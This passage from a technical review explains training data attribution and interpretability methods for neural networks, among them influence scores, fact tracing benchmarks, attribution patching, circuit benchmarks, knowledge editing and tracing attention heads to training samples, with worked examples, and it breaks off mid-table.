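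MAGIC needs the complete training run, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the samples' weights, and many standard training procedures do not. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as part of the initialisation, but then the data used in those steps get no scores. Computing scores for each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

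Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each removal size. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model of 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, MAGIC scored above 0.99 at both removal sizes. Attribution is much easier for fine-tuning on so little data than for pretraining, and nobody has shown comparable accuracy for a model's whole pretraining corpus.

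Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the amount of computation. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass through training can process a weighted mixture of many test examples. Their method, SPELL, chooses the mixtures and then estimates each test example's scores from the results. With 100 passes for 500 test examples and 1% of the data removed, it reached 0.45 on the images and 0.55 on the stories. Both values are well below MAGIC's, but SPELL used a fifth as many backward passes.

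A companion method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of exact influences on the images much more accurately than SPELL, with a relative error of 0.16 against 0.78, but its linear datamodeling score was only 0.34. These two measures can rank methods in opposite orders even though both measure agreement with the same exact influences. The relative error depends mostly on the test examples with the largest influences, whereas the linear datamodeling score weights every test example equally.

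### Scores that use no gradients

Several other methods replace the gradient with a simpler kind of similarity. The simplest is *word overlap*, usually measured by BM25, a search-engine formula that counts the words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. Using it for attribution assumes that the samples behind an output contain the same words as the output. *Text embeddings* are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text, so using them assumes that influential samples are about the same thing as the output. Neither method uses the model under study, so each would return the same list for two models with opposite behaviour, or for a model that had never seen the data. They therefore cannot by themselves show which training samples an output came from.

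*Hidden-state similarity* compares the activations that two texts produce in the model under study, commonly those of the last layer at the last token. The assumption is that a sample influences the texts whose activations resemble its own. This method has less theory behind it than the gradient scores, but it takes much less compute because it needs no backward pass.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods from these families directly:

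| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw; scaled to length one; adjusted for the Adam optimiser; weighted by inverse curvature |
| Model internals | Last-token hidden state; average hidden state; summary of attention patterns |
| External embeddings | Two embedding models of 8 billion parameters |
| Word overlap | BM25; TF-IDF, another weighting of shared words; Jaccard similarity, the share of words in common |

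They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks: general instruction following, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they applied all twelve methods to 1,000 random training documents. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so the gradients cover only the added matrices.

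They measured agreement in three ways. *Representational alignment* is whether two methods treat the same pairs of documents as similar. *Functional alignment* is the correlation between two methods' full rankings of the documents for a given test example. *Cross-method predictability* is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two random documents the other method ranks higher. For each test example, they fitted a simple rule that makes this prediction from the difference between the two documents' scores, then tested it on new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

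Representational alignment and predictability were high among the gradient methods and between the two embedding models. Full rankings agreed well only between the embedding models. Across families, all three kinds of agreement were generally low. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only within families, and the only cross-family pairs above 0.65 were between word overlap and embeddings. The overall pattern was similar across base models and tasks. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a method that needs little compute can stand in for one that needs much more only within the same family.

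Schoenegger and Roth found that the plain gradient scores and the curvature-weighted score had high representational alignment, and that each could be used to predict well which of two documents the other scored higher. Yet the scores' full rankings barely correlated. They take this to mean that the curvature weighting changes the scores but preserves information about which of two documents matters more.

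The pairwise test cannot distinguish two methods that order samples the same way from two that order them in reverse, because the fitted rule's single weight may be negative. If two methods order a share *c* of random pairs the same way, Kendall's rank correlation between them (one of the measures that Schoenegger and Roth report) is 2*c* − 1, ignoring ties. An accuracy of 0.8 on a test example therefore corresponds to a correlation of either 0.6 or −0.6. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the order must be roughly preserved for some test examples and roughly reversed for others. A reversal ranks the most harmful samples as the most helpful, so someone using the plain gradient score to shortlist helpful samples could select harmful ones instead.

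Curvature weighting doesn't always have this effect. Schoenegger and Roth approximate the inverse curvature with DataInf's formula, but Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores were almost identical to the dot products. The two studies used different models and training methods, and neither explains the discrepancy. Schoenegger and Roth also didn't retrain any models, so their results show which methods agree but not which are right.

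### Tracing facts

*Fact tracing* is the search for the training samples from which a model learned a particular fact. It became a popular test because it seems to provide correct answers to check against without retraining. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first quantitative benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They looked for facts that a language model could not produce, fine-tuned it on sentences stating those facts, and counted these sentences, typically dozens per fact, as the correct answers. They then tested whether each method ranked the correct sentences above a set of distractors.

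BM25 beat both gradient cosine and hidden-state similarity on real facts, even though Akyürek and colleagues chose layers and checkpoints to favour those two methods. They suggest two reasons. The questions and the correct sentences shared many words, which is what BM25 measures. The model may also have partly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning added little for a gradient method to detect. They call this *saturation*.

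To reduce both problems, they invented 5,000 entities with no connection to real knowledge and gave each one several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". The gradient and hidden-state methods were much more competitive on facts about these entities, especially when the wording varied.

The benchmark still counted any sentence that stated the fact as correct, whether or not it had changed the model. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) measured separately whether a passage stated a fact and whether it influenced the model. It searched a pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens for samples that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model, using gradients corrected for the optimiser and for curvature and scaled to unit length. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact. But when the finished model was trained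 for one more step on the retrieved passages, those found by the gradient method raised the probability of the correct answer more. Some of the influential passages did not contain the fact at all but strengthened general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer suits a relation. The influential passages and the passages that stated the fact overlapped more as models grew and saw more data.

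A gradient dot product approximates the effect of one more training step, so this test suits gradient methods better than removal and retraining would. The test does show that stating a fact and teaching it to a model are different properties of a text.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed the advantage that shared words give to word matching. They consistently replaced entities in the supporting training sentences with related but false ones, for example Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned a coherent falsehood. The table gives the share of the correct samples that each method placed in its top 50.

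| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC | 0.47 | 0.49 | not run |

Gradient cosine outperformed BM25, but in the largest model hidden-state similarity did just as well as gradient cosine, and the gradient dot product did worse than BM25. These results only partly support Jiao and colleagues' claim that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines here. The advantage of cosine over the dot product fits the earlier warning about long gradients.

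### Passing a retrieval test and failing a retraining test

Fact tracing is a *retrieval test*, in which researchers decide in advance which samples are relevant and a method passes if it ranks them first. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa et al., 2021) used retrieval tests for classifiers. In one, the training sample most similar to a test input had to belong to the class that the model predicted. In another, several classes were merged under one label before training, and the most similar sample had to come from the same original class as the test input. The paper recommended gradient cosine, which did best overall.

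The same-class test favors gradient cosine. A loss gradient already reflects the label, as examples P and S showed, so the method should easily return samples with the same label. Merging classes removes much of this advantage, which makes the second test more informative, but neither test measures the effect of removing a sample.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, found that success on such a test can depend heavily on its design. They paraphrased 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They then used gradient cosine to match each paraphrase to its original among five candidates with similar wording, and the match was correct 99.3% of the time. When they kept the paraphrased prompts but let the model write its own answers, accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. The second condition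 is closer to real use, since people usually want to explain what a model wrote. They describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for reliable influence rankings.

A method as simple as word overlap can pass a retrieval test and fail a retraining test. Suppose three training samples state the capital of an invented country, and a fourth lists the capitals of other countries. Word overlap ranks the three statements first, which is a perfect retrieval result. Removing any one of them doesn't change the loss, because the model still learns the fact from the other two. Removing the list raises the loss, because the model assigns a lower probability to a city coming next. A method that predicted these effects correctly would rank the list first and fail the retrieval test.

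Redundancy explains only part of the difference. A retrieval test depends on the top of a ranking, so it doesn't matter whether the sample in 5,000th place scores slightly above or below zero. The linear datamodeling score depends heavily on such samples. When a researcher removes a random 1% of the data, all three statements remain about 97% of the time, and the predicted change is a sum over hundreds of samples with small scores. A method needs the right signs and relative sizes for those small scores to predict the change well, but it can retrieve relevant documents without them. A method could also predict random removals well and still put an irrelevant document at the top of its list.

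In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues also used several attribution methods to select fine-tuning data for three target benchmarks, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each selection. Gradient cosine, which had tied for the best recall in fact tracing with a model of the same size, produced slightly lower scores than random selection on all three benchmarks: 58.4 against 60.2 on MMLU, 57.8 against 59.6 on GSM8K, and 65.5 against 65.6 on BBH. The random selections themselves differed by up to 1.5 points, so these results show no benefit from gradient cosine and are only weak evidence of harm. The gradient selection also took eleven times as much computation.

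The most relevant test of whether the top-ranked samples caused a prediction is to remove them together, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random samples. Jiao and colleagues ran a version of this test for their altered facts and report that removing the samples found by attribution methods changed the model's factual answers the most.

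## Scoring model modules, and tracing a module to the samples that shaped it

A list of influential training samples leaves open which modules of the finished network a prediction depends on.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

*Activation patching* is an ablation whose replacement values come from a second, contrasting prompt. For example, a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If Mary does the giving, the right continuation is "John". A researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the modules' outputs, then reruns the first prompt with one module's output replaced by its value from the second and lets all later modules recompute. The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the gap between the raw scores the model gives "Mary" and "John". If the gap shrinks, the module carried information about which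 name is right.

As with other ablations, the result depends on the replacement. Overwriting a module that only registers the presence of two names changes little, even if the model needs that module. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) even say in *MIB* that the contrast largely defines the task. They also give the usual reason for using this kind of replacement instead of zeros or noise, which is that the module only receives values it would really produce.

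Patching every module takes one run of the model per module. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. *Attribution patching*, a shortcut that Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects together. Let *a* be a module's output on the first prompt, *a′* its output on the second, and M the logit difference:

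true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimate = (a′ − a) · (gradient of M with respect to a)

The estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass, because backpropagation computes the slopes for all activations at once. The estimate uses the same first-order approximation that predicts a change in loss from a gradient dot product, except that here an activation changes while the parameters stay fixed.

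Gradients with respect to activations and gradients with respect to weights therefore measure different things, and a module can matter by one measure and not by the other. In an invented model, two modules each multiply their input by a single weight, and M rises by 3 for each unit that either outputs.

| Module | Weight | Input, first prompt | Input, second prompt | Attribution patching estimate | Gradient of M with respect to the weight |
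|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Silent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The idle module outputs 0 on both prompts, so it currently has no effect on M. But one training step towards a higher M, at a learning rate of 0.01, would raise its weight to 0.06 and increase M by 0.36. The silent module would add 6 to M if it received its input from the second prompt, but training on the first prompt can't change its weight because its input there is 0. Scores for training samples use weight gradients, while attribution patching uses activation gradients.

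### When the slope at one point misleads

Suppose M depends on a module's output *a* through f(a) = min(a, 1), which rises until *a* reaches 1 and is flat after that. On the first prompt *a* is 3, and on the contrasting prompt it is 0. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so the true effect is a drop of 1. The slope at *a* = 3 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect. This is *saturation*, where the module's output is far enough into the flat part of the function that a small change makes no difference, although removing the module's contribution would.

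The slope at the other end, *a* = 0, is 1, and multiplying it by the difference of 3 gives an estimate three times too large. The average slope along the path from 0 to 3 gives the right answer. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3, and 1/3 × 3 = 1.

*Integrated gradients*, which Mukund Sundararajan and two colleagues introduced in 2017, is this average multiplied by the difference. A computer estimates this product by sampling the slope at a few points. Five evenly spaced points from 0.6 to 3 give an estimate of 0.6, and fifty points give 0.96.

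Real networks produce errors of both kinds. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored *edges*, the connections through which one module's output reaches another module's input. Their estimates were only weakly related to the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, too large by a factor of about two. When they gradually moved the activation for one badly overestimated edge towards its contrasting value, the effect levelled off, as it does in the example starting from *a* = 0.

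Underestimates do more harm in practice than overestimates. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, ranking the modules by their estimates and then actually patching the top ones. The second step reveals which of those estimates were too high, but it misses any module wrongly estimated at zero, because that module is never patched.

### Repairing the estimate

Saturation is common in the attention heads of transformers. A head compares a *query*, computed at the current token, with a *key* at every earlier token, and the softmax function converts the results into weights that add up to one. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a slightly different query changes almost nothing, but the query from another prompt might move all the weight elsewhere. AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, recomputes the attention weights exactly with the replaced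 query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the invented example, this means calculating f(0) and f(3) instead of the slope of f. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation, which can occur when a module raises M directly but lowers it through a later layer. Suppose that in a 12-layer model the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total. AtP\* recomputes the estimate 12 times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, then adds the absolute values of the results and divides by 11. Blocking the layer with the indirect effect gives 10, blocking the module's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten layers gives 0.1,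 so the score is 11/11 = 1. The score matches the true total exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the module no longer ranks near the bottom of the list. This requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

On Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention modules came from recomputing the attention weights. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such local repairs miss the main source of error. They measured how sharply M curves as a single neuron's activation changes, and compared this with the curvature of that neuron's own activation function. M's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The two findings are compatible because queries and keys feed directly into a saturating function, whereas the output of a head or neuron passes through many later layers before it affects M.

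Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the approximation, half the curvature of M along the difference *a′* − *a*, which takes one more backward pass. This term would not help with min(a, 1), because the curvature at *a* = 3 is also zero. When the difference is large, they split the path between *a* and *a′* into several steps and correct each one, which resembles integrated gradients.

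They tested the methods on 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they averaged the error over the five modules with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. Plain attribution patching had errors between 7% and 69%. On the task with Mary and John in Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step correction reduced the error from 20% to 3.5%. In GPT-2, one head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and a correction moved it up to 12th. Factual recall was much harder, with errors of 42% to 69% for plain attribution patching and 32% to 64% for the best method on each model. A map of where a model recalls a fact could therefore be badly wrong if it relies only on gradients, even with corrections.

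Most of the remaining error may come from a few modules, so patching those modules exactly may remove most of it. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Accurate estimates for single modules don't guarantee a good circuit, because modules interact. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to test whole circuits. After a method ranks a network's edges or modules, the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on through ten sizes up to the full network. At each size, it sets everything else to its value on a contrasting prompt. The *faithfulness* of a circuit is the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers, so it is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model.

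Two scores summarise the resulting curve. CPR is the area under it, and a higher value means the circuit performs the task more strongly. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and a lower value is better because it means the circuit behaves more like the full model.

The best overall method in the original comparison was EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024. One version moves the input from one prompt to the other in five steps, lets all activations change with it, and averages the gradients. Another version interpolates the activations layer by layer, so its computation also grows with the number of layers. The table gives some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report.

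| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
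| Attribution patching of whole modules | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients greatly improved the result for names in Qwen-2.5 but worsened the result for the hard science questions. Whole modules did poorly throughout, probably because keeping a module means keeping all its outgoing edges.

Exact patching was best on GPT-2 but, surprisingly, much worse than its own approximation on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues mention that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it tests one edge at a time. Suppose M = min(a + b, 1), where *a* and *b* are both 1 on the original prompt and both 0 on the contrasting prompt. Overwriting either one with its contrasting value leaves M at 1, so exact patching gives both a score of zero, although overwriting both lowers M to 0. If integrated gradients move both from 0 to 1 together, the slope of M with respect to each is 1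 for the first half of the path and 0 after it, so each gets a score of 0.5. Leave-one-out retraining has the same problem as exact patching when the training set contains two near copies of a sample.

Later entries improved on these baselines. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective strategies combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradient with rules for passing relevance backwards, also worked well on MIB's edges.

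Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report a score of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each step, it picks a random circuit size, keeps the highest-ranked components, blends the others towards their contrasting values, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the behaviour. They prove that the first adjustment is equivalent to the gradient times the difference in activation, and that one step averaged over circuit sizes is equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. The gain over those methods comes from training for more steps.

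The size of the lead needs careful interpretation because this leaderboard score is a CPR. An average faithfulness of 5.6 means that the circuits produce a far larger logit difference than the full model does, so they leave out components that normally reduce it. Such circuits show what drives a behaviour but don't reproduce the model's normal computation. Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR, noting that the largest circuits dominate it and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25. On their own measure, which gives small circuits more weight, their method beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the type of component. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with theirs mainly about MLP blocks and hardly at all about attention heads.

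### Finding a fact and editing it

Developers have used localisation to decide where to change a model. If an MLP block in layer 6 supplies the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, editing that block's weights seems a natural way to make the model answer something else. ROME, a 2022 editing method, does this by rewriting one weight matrix in one MLP block.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the reasoning fact by fact. They located facts by *causal tracing*, a type of activation patching. They first added noise to the subject's tokens, which in one case cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the clean outputs of MLP blocks in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned. They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, then used ROME at nine layers to make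 the model give a false answer.

The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. The average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. However, the result also held for other measures of success, a second dataset, a second model and less reliable editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

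Hase and colleagues favour the explanation that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. The residual stream accumulates information from all layers, so an edit to one layer can override what another contributes. The idle module in the invented example is an extreme case, because patching it has no effect but changing its weight changes the answer. Tracing finds where activations carry a fact, but weights elsewhere may also be able to alter it.

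More recent work suggests that tracing helps identify the general region but not the layer for a particular fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. The result for the Space Needle moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but anyone who relied on tracing to choose a layer to edit in these cases would choose a different one depending on how the prompt was worded.

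Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found better agreement between tracing and editing when results were averaged over many facts. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words in any order, using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. In both kinds of model, tracing pointed to MLP blocks in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject. Edits worked best around there and failed much more often at tokens after the subject. But the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers without matching them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

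### From a module to its training samples

Patching can identify a module but not the training data that gave the module its function. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, connect the two by changing the influence function. Instead of a sample's effect on the test loss, they estimate its effect on a *probe function*, a number that measures how well one module does its job:

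score of a sample = −(sample gradient) · H⁻¹ × (gradient of the probe function)

Both gradients and the curvature matrix H cover only the chosen module's parameters. Training lowers a sample's loss, whereas a higher value of the probe function is better, so the minus sign makes scores positive for samples that strengthen the module.

Restricting the score to one module can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example, with the inverse curvature included, sample A scored 0.2 and sample B scored 10. If the module contained only the first parameter and the probe function were the negative of the test loss, A would still score 0.2, but B would score zero.

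Chen and colleagues studied two types of attention head. A *previous-token head* attends to the token just before the current one. Its probe function is the average attention weight on that token in random sequences, and the calculation uses the matrices that compute queries and keys. An *induction head* continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier in a passage, the head raises the probability of "B" when "A" occurs again. Its probe function uses random sequences that repeat, and measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token to be copied. This calculation uses all four of the head's matrices, and EK-FAC approximates the curvature.

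They trained the four smallest models of the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, and saved frequent checkpoints. Scoring the whole training corpus would have taken too long, so for each head they scored every sample from the period in which it formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, that period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contained 1,024,000 samples. Scoring this period also partly addresses Grosse and colleagues' concern that influence functions computed on a finished model would miss the formation of circuits. But these models are far from converged, so the derivation gives little assurance and the evidence has to come from retraining.

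#### Removing and repeating the top samples

Chen and colleagues retrained each model in two ways, cancelling the gradients of the highest-scoring samples in the removal runs and inserting extra copies of those samples in the augmentation runs. They usually used 8% to 12% of the scored samples, for example 100,000 for the induction head of the smallest model. They then tracked how strongly an induction head attended to the token it should copy, or a previous-token head to the preceding token.

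Removing the high-influence samples delayed or weakened the heads in all four models, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. Random samples are a weak control, though, because any text with many repetitions might promote a head that copies. For the induction head, Chen and colleagues also built a control set matched for repeated two- and three-token phrases, type of source, and entropy (a measure of how varied the text is). The samples chosen by influence still had the strongest effect. They also worked better than samples chosen with a probe function that measured only where the head attends, not what it copies.

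In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the top samples determined how fast an induction head formed, but the rest of the corpus was enough to form one eventually. This is a weaker result than their claim that the top samples are necessary for the heads to develop. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without those samples. In one run, the researchers cancelled the gradients of 95% of the samples in a training interval, and the induction score still rose. High-scoring samples were also spread evenly over training rather than clustered when the head appeared. When samples from other periods replaced the influential ones in steps 1,400 to 1,500, they worked about as well, while random replacements did clearly worse.

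#### The kinds of data that mattered

The top samples for induction heads were repetitive, and many looked like rubbish. They included XML files with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data, LaTeX source, program code, database rows, and a string that repeated the same four letters. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top samples were more abstract, such as alphabetical word lists, tables of monthly figures and web page styling. Chen and colleagues did not retrain these larger models, so the effect of those samples is untested.

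To test whether the structure of the text was what mattered, they gave the 2,000 highest-scoring samples from the smallest model to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The table shows the induction scores at the end of the training period, with and without this synthetic text.

| Model | Synthetic samples inserted | Score without | Score with | Change |
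|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

Patterns from the largest model's own top samples raised its score by only 2.6%, less than patterns from the smallest model did. In the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than the natural top samples up to 50,000 insertions, but natural text worked better at 100,000, perhaps because the synthetic patterns had become too monotonous.

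The same interventions also changed *in-context learning*, which Chen and colleagues measured by how much lower the loss is late in a long passage than at its start. In-context learning improved when induction heads formed faster and worsened when they formed more slowly. They present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. For example, repetitive text could also teach a model to use earlier context through other modules.

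#### One head or the whole mechanism

The samples that scored highest for one induction head in the smallest model also scored high for the model's other induction heads, and about ten times lower for most other heads. Adding or removing these samples changed the other induction heads too. So the scores seem to identify data that shapes a type of computation, even though the formula contains only one head's parameters.

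In the 160-million-parameter model, heads were less closely tied to particular functions. After an intervention, some induction heads weakened sharply while others grew stronger, and one that lost 0.26 of its score stopped behaving as an induction head. A score for a single head can't predict when a function will shift between heads. It also omits indirect effects. An induction head typically relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the induction head's score doesn't count samples that improve only the earlier head. Chen and colleagues considered adding up the influence along the whole path but decided against it because the sum wouldn't show which of the two heads a sample had shaped.

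## Why two gradients agree or differ inside a network

Attribution scores for training samples, whether for a whole model or a single attention head, start from the product of two gradients. It is easiest to see what makes this product large by looking at one layer. Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply a list of inputs by a grid of weights, and every gradient in these layers has a simple form.

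### Activation times error

Let *a* be the list of activations that enter a linear layer at one token position. Let *b* be the *error signal*, the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, which backpropagation computes. The weight from input *i* to output *j* affects the loss only through output *j*. Changing the weight changes that output by aᵢ times as much, so the slope for this weight is aᵢ × bⱼ. The layer's gradient at this position is the grid of all these products.

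Suppose one example has activations (1, 2) and errors (1, −1), and another has activations (2, 1) and errors (1, 0). Their gradients are (1, −1, 2, −2) and (2, 0, 1, 0), and the dot product is 4. The activations also have a dot product of 4, and the errors have a dot product of 1. In general,

gradient dot product = (a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

and the gradient cosine is likewise the cosine of the activations times the cosine of the errors. In the earlier two-parameter model, the activations of P and Q have a cosine of 0.8 and their errors have the same sign, so the gradient cosine is 0.8. P and S have identical activations and errors of opposite sign, so theirs is −1.

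The activations depend on the text and on everything the model computed before the layer. The error signal depends on the target and on what the later layers do with the layer's output. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) saves memory by using the factorisation of the gradient into these two parts. It computes the gradient dot product for every pair of samples in a batch from one backward pass, without building any sample's full gradient.

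*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the two factors to choose extra training data for robots. A recording from the same scene as the target task, but with a different action, can have similar activations and an opposing error, so training on it would push the robot's prediction the wrong way. The paper's score multiplies the similarity of the activations by the agreement of the errors. It needs no backward pass because it uses the error at the output in place of the error signal inside the network. This substitution is exact only if the part of the model that produces the action is linear. On one benchmark, robots trained with the selected recordings succeeded in 35.3% of attempts, compared with 30.9% for a random selection. On a larger benchmark the gain was 0.9 points, about the size of the variation between training runs.

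### Same rule with cosine 0, different inputs with cosine 0.9

Two gradients can have a cosine of 0 even when the network applies the same rule to both predictions. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, each with a weight of 1. The activations are (1, 0) for one prediction and (0, 1) for another, and the error signals are equal. The neuron does the same addition both times, but each gradient concerns a different weight. In the factorisation, the activation cosine is 0 and the error cosine is 1, so the gradient cosine is 0 × 1 = 0. A model that counts by one rule could produce this result if it represents "five" and "fifteen" with separate activations.

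If the neuron has a third input, a background feature that equals 3 in both cases (perhaps because both texts are in English), the activations become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their dot product is 9 and each has length √10, so the cosine is 0.9, although the task-specific parts are as different as before. Even if the neuron's weight on the background feature were zero, like the idle module's weight in the earlier example, the feature would still account for the similarity while contributing nothing to either output.

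*Centring* partly fixes this by subtracting the average over many examples before comparing them. If every example has the background feature and exactly one of ten equally common task-specific features, centring lowers the cosine between two examples with different task-specific features from 0.9 to −0.11. Jeong and colleagues centre both the activations and the errors. However, centring can also remove the evidence of a mechanism that every example in the set uses.

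### Many positions and many layers

A language model processes a text at many token positions, and the layer's gradient is the sum of the grids from all of them. The dot product of two texts' gradients is therefore a double sum:

sum over every position *s* in text 1 and every position *t* in text 2 of (aₛ · aₜ) × (bₛ · bₜ)

Comparing the gradients of a 200-token text and a 300-token text involves 60,000 pairs of positions, only one of which is the pair of final answers. The other pairs, including those of punctuation marks and instructions, can outweigh it.

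Averaging the activations over positions before comparing texts loses the link between each activation and its error. For example, two texts could both have activations (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second, with errors of 1 and −1 in the first text and −1 and 1 in the second. Their average activations are identical, but their gradients are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a cosine of −1. Jeong and colleagues accept this kind of information loss when they approximate the activations by their average for models that attend to several observation tokens.

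The dot product of two full gradients is the sum of their dot products in each layer, so the layers with the longest gradients largely determine the cosine for the whole network. Suppose two examples have gradients of length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of 0, and gradients of length 1 in another, with a cosine of 1. The overall cosine is 1/101, or about 0.01. If the second layer contains the mechanism of interest, the overall cosine barely reflects the agreement there.

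### One function, many cosines

The lengths of the gradients in different layers depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Consider a small network that computes

f(x) = w₂ × relu(w₁ · x)

where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Start with w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = 1. Multiplying w₁ by a positive number *c* and dividing w₂ by *c* leaves the output the same for every possible input. No test of the network's behaviour could detect the change.

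The gradients change with *c*. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give an output of 1, so if both targets are 0, the errors are equal. The slopes for w₁ are proportional to w₂, so they shrink as *c* grows, while the slope for w₂ is proportional to the relu output, so it grows.

| *c* | w₁ | w₂ | Gradient for (1, 0) | Gradient for (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
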